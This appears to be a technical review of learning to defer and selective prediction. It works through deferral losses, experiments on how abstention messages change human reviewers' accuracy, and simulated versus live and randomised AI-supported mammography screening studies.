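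With a review budget, the operator ranks cases by m − h and defers from the top until the budget runs out or the difference falls to k. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, derive the best rules under a cap on deferrals and under other constraints, such as limits on differences between groups. They prove that the best non-random rule can be very hard to compute. If cases come in a few types of different sizes, choosing which types to defer in full resembles the knapsack problem. Deferring a random subset of the cases of one type removes the difficulty, much as choosing randomly among tied scores does for a classifier with a capped rejection rate.

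### Learning to defer

Nobody knows h for a new X-ray, but a model can estimate it from past X-rays that have both the true label and the label a radiologist gave. This approach, called learning to defer, dates from a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out a training method that leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough network. The network has one output for each class and an extra one for "defer", and a softmax turns them into shares. Each training X-ray raises the share of the true label. If the radiologist also got that X-ray right, it raises the share of "defer" as well. The loss for one X-ray is

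−log(share of the true label) − [1 if the radiologist was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

Let q be the probability that the radiologist is right. At the optimum, each class has a share equal to its probability divided by 1 + q, and "defer" has a share of q/(1 + q). "Defer" therefore has the largest share exactly when the radiologist is more likely to be right than the model. If the probability of pneumonia is 0.7 and q is 0.9, the shares are 0.37 for "pneumonia", 0.16 for "no pneumonia" and 0.47 for "defer". This is the rule above with free reviews. Mozannar and Sontag show that a price for reviews can be added.

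An alternative is to train the classifier as usual, estimate h separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this makes poor use of a model with limited flexibility. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. Trained alone on both groups, the classifier fits neither. Trained together with the deferral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. But *Who Should Predict?* (2023) shows that finding the best pair of classifier and deferral rule is computationally hard even when both are linear.

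### Few labels, changing data and tired experts

Most data sets record the right answer but not what a particular person would have said. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) identifies this as one of the two main obstacles to learning to defer. With several reviewers the data are even sparser, because usually only one of them has seen each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains a single model of the whole team, with the reviewer's identity as an input, so it can use everyone's decisions to predict the errors of a reviewer with few records. Researchers also make up for missing data with synthetic reviewers. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection data set for testing these methods, includes some who rely heavily on a model's score.

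A learned deferral rule can become less effective when the data change. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five uncertainty scores on 101,442 eye photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. As the learned methods deferred more images, their accuracy on the rest rose at first, then fell once the deferral rate passed about 15% for one method and 40% for the other. One of them had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have misclassified them. Adding visual noise to the images lowered that method's accuracy at every deferral rate. Three of the uncertainty scores, including the highest class probability, worked as intended on the original images, and two still did on the noisy ones. Dropout performed badly on both the original and noisy images.

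However, neither learned method in this study used human decisions. The researchers trained both with a fixed penalty for deferring and scored only the images that the model kept. The results are evidence that a trained "defer" output can be unstable, but they don't test the main advantage of learning to defer, which is that the model can learn where the reviewer makes mistakes.

A reviewer's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases early in the morning but 72% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues give the deferral rule the reviewer's recent record, so that it can send fewer cases to someone who is tiring. They tested this on simulated reviewers whose accuracy changed in the same way as that of three people who had labelled CIFAR-10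 photographs. Team accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with standard learning to defer. When they replayed each person's 200 answers instead, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the smallest was indistinguishable from zero.

Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue in advance, since withholding the reviewer's recent record reduced it by at most 0.36 points. The tests on chest X-rays and hate speech also used simulated reviewers, and for the X-rays Mou and colleagues deliberately amplified the fatigue. In all the simulations, a reviewer's accuracy depends on the time but not on the case, so they leave out the possibility that the same cases are hard for both the classifier and the reviewer. In practice, a system that rarely defers to a tired reviewer would also get little evidence that the reviewer has recovered.

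### The most accurate model and the best teammate

Knowing that a person will handle some cases can change which model is best. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, study a person who sees a model's recommendation and its confidence, and either accepts it or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the case costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a on every case, the person should accept when the model's confidence is at least

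a − λ/(1 + β).

This is the same rule as for deferring, with λ/(1 + β) as the penalty for a review. With a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the person accepts recommendations with a confidence of 0.75 or more. The model's accuracy below 0.75 doesn't affect the team's performance. A model can therefore be less accurate on cases the person will solve anyway, if this makes it confidently right on more of the others.

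Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff instead of accuracy. The table shows their results for linear models, with the payoff calculated from actual right and wrong decisions.

| Data set | Accuracy, standard → team training | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
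| German credit | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

The invented example shows that a much less accurate model can make a better team. But the payoff fell on all four real data sets, including with small neural networks. On two of the data sets it fell to exactly 0.500, the payoff when the person solves every case alone, so the trained models had apparently stopped making confident recommendations. Expected payoff, which uses the model's own probabilities, rose on most of these data sets, and Bansal and colleagues discuss this mismatch at length. The experiments also assume that the person is an oracle who is always right, but that each case the person solves reduces the payoff.

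### What experiments with people have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

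The second result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI classified about 73% of bird photographs correctly, people about 81%, and people with AI about 90%. When the same design was used for detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

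These averages are weak evidence about deferral. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the person could overrule a correct AI answer on any case. When a classifier defers, by contrast, its confident answers are final. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

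Newer reviews find much the same for language models. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which clinicians working with language models did not reliably beat the better of the clinician alone and the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison requires the AI's performance alone, which only 171 of the results included. Experiments in which people and AI divided the work had better results on both comparisons. That is encouraging for deferral, but those experiments may have differed in other ways, and dividing a task into parts is not the same as dividing cases by confidence.

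## Do people decide as usual when told the model has abstained?

Testing a model together with real reviewers is slow and expensive, so researchers often estimate their combined accuracy by using decisions that people made earlier, without AI, for the cases the model defers. This assumes that radiologists who know the model has deferred an X-ray will decide as they would without the model. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, for example, acknowledges that its simulation leaves out human–AI interaction.

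Suppose the reviewer's error rate on deferred cases is e in the stored decisions and e′ when the reviewer knows the model has deferred. The simulation then overstates team accuracy by α × (e′ − e). In the ten-case example, where α = 0.3, a rise in the radiologist's error rate from 40% to 50% would cut team accuracy from 0.78 to 0.75. If the message makes the radiologist more careful and the error rate falls, the simulation understates team accuracy.

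### A test with wildlife photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption on photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a conservation project with motion-triggered cameras. Wind and heat also trigger the cameras, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. A group of AI models scores each picture for whether it contains an animal, and the system defers pictures whose scores fall within a certain range.

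The researchers recruited 198 people online, trained them briefly, and showed each of them 80 deferred pictures. They chose the pictures so that the model was right about exactly half of them. Every participant saw 20 pictures with each of four kinds of message. (The last two accuracies are calculated from averages in the paper.)

| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
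| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

Telling participants only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder. They had no data on how long people spent on each picture, which could have tested this.

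Some of the difference may come from the pictures without a message. Participants didn't know that the model had deferred all 80 pictures, so after seeing some marked as deferred, they may have assumed that the unmarked ones were easier and looked at them less carefully. The 58.4% is therefore not quite the accuracy of people working without AI.

### Why showing the prediction lowered accuracy

With no message, participants were right about roughly 66% of the pictures that the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong, which is close to guessing. Showing them only the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, when the model was wrong.

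Bondi and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the number of answers the prediction could change. When the model is right, most people already agree with it, so few answers are left to correct. When the model is wrong, about half of people disagree with it, and seeing its prediction can lead them to abandon a right answer.

The figures fit this explanation well. When the model was right, about 34 of every 100 unaided answers disagreed with it, and seeing the prediction changed 5.1 of them, or 15%. When the model was wrong, about 51 of every 100 disagreed, and seeing the prediction changed 8.7 of them, or 17%. Participants were about as easy to persuade in both cases, but more right answers were lost than wrong ones fixed because more of their answers disagreed with the model when it was wrong. They also followed the model more when unsure, as seeing its prediction raised agreement by 11.6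 points among low-confidence answers and 4.5 points among high-confidence ones.

Whether showing people the model's predictions helps overall therefore depends on how often the predictions are right. At these rates, the gains and losses cancel out when the model is right about 63% of the time, since 0.63 × 5.1 is about the same as 0.37 × 8.7. The model was right on about 97.8% of the pictures it did not defer, so its predictions would probably have helped people with those.

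### What these reviewers would add in use

In a test on about 150,000 pictures, the system deferred about 1%, and the model's own answers were correct for about 57.7% of those. An oracle would correct the other 42.3%, raising accuracy over all pictures by 0.01 × 0.423, or about 0.42 percentage points.

The participants would add much less. When they saw no prediction, they were right about 66.3% of the pictures that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. With those two kinds of picture in the proportions of the real deferral pool, their accuracy would be

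0.577 × 0.663 + 0.423 × 0.505 = 0.596.

This is only 1.9 points higher than the model's own accuracy on the same pictures. By the identity for team accuracy, their reviews would add 0.01 × 0.019, or about 0.02 percentage points, a twentieth of what the oracle adds. If the deferral message raised their accuracy by another 3.5 points here too, the gain would be about 0.05 percentage points.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the participants were lay people with a few minutes of training and the researchers had resampled the pictures to balance right and wrong predictions. Practised reviewers might do much better. Two experts who work with the Serengeti pictures took the same survey, and both were more accurate when they knew about the deferral, but two people are too few to estimate how much an expert team would gain. Whatever its effect on accuracy, the system also saves labour,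 as Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would check about 1,000 pictures a month instead of 109,000.

### Clinicians and withheld predictions

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians. They read case descriptions, based on real hospital records, of patients with acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath, and decided how to treat them. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each has its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them. The AI therefore makes three predictions per patient, one for each cause, and can withhold one while showing the others.

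The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. Before starting, the 134 had to confirm that when the AI deferred, it might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

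The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. This separates how clinicians react to an abstention from how well a confidence score finds errors, but the selection is far more accurate than a real score could achieve. On the wildlife pictures, the model was right on more than half of the pictures it deferred.

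The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the researchers had marked for withholding, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Without AI | Predictions shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
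| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their baseline. It did not reduce missed treatments, which were as common as when clinicians saw the mostly wrong predictions. The researchers note that missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one in this condition.

The increase in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the drop in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The intervals are wide, partly because the withheld predictions came from only 23 patients. They also overlap heavily, but the significance tests account for repeated decisions by the same clinicians and on the same patients, so overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference. (The rows come from separate statistical models and don't fit together exactly. With an accuracy of 55%, clinicians were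 wrong 45% of the time, yet neither type of error has a rate above 42%.)

Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome in the registered plan, returned almost to baseline when the AI abstained. This is consistent with the usual assumption, but overall accuracy can hide a change in the types of error clinicians make. They missed 46% of the diagnoses that were present, compared with 39% without AI, and wrongly diagnosed 21% of those that were absent, compared with 28%. Neither change was significant, but they suggest that clinicians became more reluctant to diagnose a condition when the AI abstained on it.

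The researchers offer two explanations, neither of which the study tested. Clinicians may have taken an abstention to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that an abstention didn't mean this. Or the displayed predictions may have come to mind more easily, which made the other conditions seem less likely.

The three patients without AI always came first, and no group continued without AI, so clinicians may have missed more treatments simply because they were further into the survey. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, which fits this explanation. On the conditions that the AI predicted accurately, missed treatments fell slightly in both groups, which is evidence against a general decline, although the accurate predictions may have offset one. The survey also lacked the pressure of a real ward, and the researchers think more training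 with the tool might have reduced the effect.

Exploratory results suggest that experience with decision-support tools may matter. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI abstained. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%. The researchers did not test whether these groups differed significantly. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians, so something other than experience could explain the gap.

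### Why the results differ

Abstention made people more accurate with the wildlife pictures, but clinicians missed more treatments. One reason may be that people inferred different things from the deferrals. When a model makes only one prediction, deferring it suggests only that the picture is hard. But a clinician who sees "likely" for pneumonia and a deferral for heart failure may decide that pneumonia explains the symptoms and stop looking for other causes.

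The participants and the measures also differed. Lay people who were paid a flat fee to look for distant animals may have been able to try harder, whereas clinicians were perhaps already trying hard. Bondi and colleagues compared the messages by accuracy and did not report missed animals and false sightings separately, so their participants might also have become more reluctant to say "yes" without this showing in the results.

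In a third experiment, telling people that an AI had delegated the task to them made no difference. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bears and boats. A learning-to-defer model delegated a photograph when it estimated that a person was more likely than the model to classify it correctly. One group knew that an AI had delegated their photographs. A second group worked on photographs from the same pool without knowing this, and a third worked on a random selection.

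Both groups with delegated photographs did better than the group with random ones, and knowing about the delegation had no detectable effect. This design gives a cleaner baseline than the wildlife experiment, because people in the uninformed group never saw a deferral message. But with 196 people split among three groups, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. The delegation rule also differed, favouring photographs that people tend to get right, so a delegated photograph wasn't necessarily difficult.

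### When most deferred cases have the same answer

Even if the message has no effect, deferral changes the sequence of cases a reviewer sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that deferral rules can select heavily from one class. They applied three rules to chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the rules deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. They also ran tests with tweets and galaxy images, making one class scarce in the training data. Under most of the rules, that class then made up about 90% of the deferred cases.

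They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. All the participants read that an AI had passed these images on to a person. The proportion of smooth galaxies was 50%, 90% or 10%, and nobody received any feedback. (The two accuracies marked "about" are calculated from the others.)

| Galaxies shown | Accuracy on smooth ones | Accuracy on non-smooth ones | Overall accuracy |
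|---|---|---|---|
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class was more common. They seem to have spread their answers too evenly. The table implies that when 90% of the galaxies were smooth, people answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time.

A simulation based on stored decisions would miss this. With the accuracies from the evenly mixed batch, it would predict an overall accuracy of about 73% for the batch that was 90% smooth and 77% for the one that was 10% smooth. The actual figures were 8 and 11 points lower. At a rejection rate of 10%, a gap that size would lower team accuracy by about one point.

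Pesenti and colleagues attribute the result to the "test-taker's effect", in which people who have given the same answer many times in a row start to doubt it and switch. In the uneven batches, switches after longer runs were more often wrong. But this pattern could appear even if people never doubted their answers. If 90% of the galaxies are smooth, a long run is usually a run of "smooth" answers, and a switch to "non-smooth" will usually be wrong because few of the galaxies are non-smooth.

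People searching for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or cancers on mammograms, tend to make the opposite error and miss the rare class. The galaxy participants had no reason to expect either class to be rare. A radiologist who knows that most patients are healthy might react differently to an uneven batch. The experiment also had no group that worked without being told about an AI, so the effect may occur in any uneven batch, whether or not a model has deferred.

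### Effects on later advice

Abstaining on some cases can also change how people treat the predictions they do see. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this in a preregistered experiment with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four, chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people changed their answer to follow it.

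Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 53.3% followed the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% when it always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%. The difference in abstention's effect between the two groups was statistically significant, although the decline among less confident users was not significant by itself. Averaging over all participants would have hidden most of this difference.

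Confident users who received advice on every decision seem to have tired of it. When their initial decision was wrong, they accepted the advice 56.7% of the time early in the experiment and 41.4% later. In the group with abstentions, acceptance rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this difference to the mental effort of weighing each recommendation, and confident users did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But in their analysis, the reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

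The group that always received advice also met more disagreement, which complicates the comparison. Where the AI abstained for the other group, it recommended a particular good option to this one, whatever the person had chosen. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that the extra disagreement caused the decline, since confident users who had met more of it were no less likely to accept advice later.

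### Can people learn what a model's uncertainty means?

If clinicians misread an abstention at first, practice might correct the mistake. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied how people learn a related skill, interpreting an AI's stated confidence. In each of 50 rounds, 200 people saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and its confidence, then judged whether the answer was right. The puzzle gave no clue, so they could learn only from immediate feedback. The AI was right half the time, but someone who used its confidence perfectly could have judged 97% of its answers correctly.

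| AI's stated confidence | Accuracy in first 10 rounds | Accuracy in last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe a person's belief about the AI with the formula

log-odds of the AI being right = b + w × (log-odds of its stated confidence),

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. People started out trusting, so that a stated confidence of 50% suggested to them that the AI was right about 65% of the time. Those who saw an overconfident AI learned to lower b, and those who saw an underconfident one learned to raise it.

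Reversed confidence was harder because w had to become negative. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of that group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Their average w had fallen to about zero, so they had stopped using the confidence score but hadn't learned to read it backwards.

The researchers who tested the clinicians cite this experiment as a possible explanation for why those with AI experience were less affected by abstentions. But Li and Steyvers gave people an answer after every round. A clinician who withholds steroids after the AI defers may not find out for days whether the patient needed them, and may never learn whether the abstention affected the decision.

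## Do gains simulated from stored decisions appear in practice?

Experiments with volunteers are one of several ways to estimate how well a person and a model will work together. The table lists these ways from weakest evidence to strongest. Each drops an assumption that the one above it needs.

| Source of the reviewer's answers | Assumption it removes | Main assumption left |
|---|---|---|
| An oracle | None | The reviewer is always right |
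| An invented error rate | The reviewer never errs | The guess is right for the deferred cases |
| Recorded human decisions | The guess is right for the deferred cases | People decide the same way once the AI is in use |
| An experiment with people | People decide the same way once the AI is in use | The participants, cases and stakes resemble real work |
| Live use | The participants, cases and stakes resemble real work | Cases handled with and without AI are otherwise alike |

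Random assignment makes the last assumption unnecessary. A live study without random assignment can be weaker evidence of causation than a randomised laboratory experiment, such as the test of deferral messages on wildlife photographs.

Researchers have both simulated AI systems in breast screening and used them on real patients, so several of these steps can be compared. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting or a third reader, and the programme recalls women with suspicious findings for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the readers find, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear.

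### Two simulations

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig and colleagues (2022) used decisions that German radiologists had recorded before any AI was involved. Their AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 1. It labels scores below a low threshold normal and scores above a high threshold suspicious, and a radiologist decides the cases in between. For the main test, Leibig and colleagues used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that supplied no training data. They weighted the results to match the true share of cancers and compared them with the decisions of a single radiologist before the consensus meeting.

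Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when an existing AI should defer to clinicians. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each AI score. It smooths these estimates because cancers are rare, then defers at scores where the clinicians did better. The main test covered 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months.

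| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: one radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Germany: AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Germany: AI that defers to one radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| England: two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| England: AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| England: CoDoC, set to raise sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| England: CoDoC, set to raise specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

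The English readers have much lower sensitivity because their test includes cancers that were found up to 39 months later. The German test includes only cancers found at screening, so two German readers together would score 100% by definition.

In both countries, the combination did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone and required far less human reading. The German AI correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations without a radiologist, and CoDoC reduced the number of human readers per case from 2.1 to 0.7. At CoDoC's higher-sensitivity setting, specificity was one percentage point lower than that of the human readers. Dvijotham and colleagues call this "non-inferior", using a margin of five percentage points. At the rate of cancer in this test, the drop means about 18 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The other setting improved both measures, though sensitivity rose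 only slightly.

Assuming an oracle would have greatly exaggerated the gain in the German study. On the data that Leibig and colleagues used to set the thresholds, about 3% of cancers scored below the low threshold and about 2% of normal examinations scored above the high one. If a perfect reviewer had decided the cases in between, sensitivity would have been about 97% and specificity about 98%. That sensitivity is roughly 10 points higher than one radiologist's, whereas the recorded decisions gave a gain of 2.6 points.

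Dvijotham and colleagues also simulated deferral for tuberculosis screening, where it did not always help. They used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half of them for testing, and five commercial AI systems that decide who needs a laboratory test. Deferring some X-rays to a radiologist raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over the AI alone for three of the systems, but gave no significant improvement for the two most accurate. They then fitted a very flexible deferral rule directly to the test data, which should give the best result that any rule based on the AI's score could achieve, but it did little better than the AI alone.

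### Live use in Germany

The PRAIM study evaluated a commercial version of the German system in routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one of the two radiologists used the AI software for 260,739 of these women, and neither used it for the other 201,079.

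The software tagged 56.7% of all examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. If the software rated an examination highly suspicious, the radiologist first read it without help. The software showed an alert only if the radiologist judged the examination normal, and the radiologist could then accept or reject the alert. The software therefore never made a final decision, and the study did not reduce the number of readings.

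After statistical adjustment, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given who the readers were and whether the AI had tagged the examination as normal. Before the adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 in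 the group read without AI, and 44.5 recalls compared with 38.4. The adjustment made the gain in detection larger and turned the increase in recalls into a slight decrease. Several other adjustment methods gave similar results, but they can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident prediction. In practice, they accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations tagged normal to consensus meetings. These made up a quarter of the AI group's consensus meetings and led to only 20 cancer diagnoses.

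This may explain why one of the simulated gains did not appear. In the simulation, the share of healthy women whom a single radiologist wrongly flagged fell from 6.6% to 5.7%, which should mean fewer consensus meetings. In PRAIM, the rate of consensus meetings was 1.4% higher with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, consensus meetings would have been 19.4% less common than without AI and recalls 15.0% less common, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher.

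That calculation is a simulation from stored decisions. It assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they do now, although cancer would be about 2.4 times as common in those examinations. The galaxy experiment suggests that a change like this can affect people's decisions.

However, cancer detection rose by 17.6% in PRAIM, more than the simulation suggested. The simulated increase in sensitivity, from 87.2% to 89.8%, means about 3% more cancers found. But the simulation's test set contained only cancers that at least one of two radiologists had found, so it could not count any that the AI found and both radiologists missed. In PRAIM, an alert could lead to the diagnosis of such a cancer. The simulation also compared the AI system with one radiologist, while PRAIM compared it with two.

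### A randomised trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial prevented radiologists from choosing which cases to read with AI by randomly assigning women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) analysed 105,915 of these women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score as they read. For mammograms scoring 8 or more, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas after a first look without them.

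| | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 260,739 | 201,079 | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 37.4 | 38.3 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Human readings | Two per case | Two per case | 61,248 | 109,692 |

(The rates for PRAIM are the adjusted ones, and the readings for MASAI include those at consensus meetings.)

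In MASAI, radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%), and did 44.2% fewer readings with AI. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. It counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the rate was 12% lower with AI (95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). This met the trial's target of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it doesn't establish a reduction. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

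The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, though none of the increase was in the lowest grade.

### Comparing the trial with earlier predictions

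Before the trial, researchers had run the same version of the AI on old mammograms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening had found received the top risk score. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the figure was 85% (208 of 244). This is close to the earlier result, although cancers with a top score were also more likely to be found, because two radiologists read those mammograms.

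In the same earlier studies, the AI gave the top score to 45% of interval cancers. If a perfect reader had checked every mammogram with that score, the number of interval cancers would have fallen by 45%. The trial's 95% interval rules out a reduction that large. Radiologists have to find the cancers among many healthy women with the same score, and some cancers may not be recognisable on the image. A better AI may not help much. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the trial's version, but both versions gave it to about the same share of interval cancers.

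The trial routed cases by their risk of cancer, while the German simulation deferred cases in which the AI was unsure. When the disease is rare, these rules select many of the same cases. As with the toxic comments, the most uncertain cases are those with a probability closest to 0.5. Among the trial's first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in about 7% of those with the top score and in 28% of those in the highest-scoring 1%. Both rates are below 50%, so the riskiest cases were also mostly the most uncertain ones. A bigger difference is that in the trial a radiologist read every mammogram, while in the simulation the AI made the final decision on the lowest and highest scores.

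Radiologists in the trial were instructed to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. If the system had recalled all 655 automatically, the AI group would have had about 36% more recalls in total.

Showing the AI's output to radiologists may also have increased detection. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study could not see the AI's results while reading. Hernström and colleagues note that in ScreenTrustCAD and a Hungarian study, a single reader plus AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two readers without AI. The software and the routing also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the AI's results.

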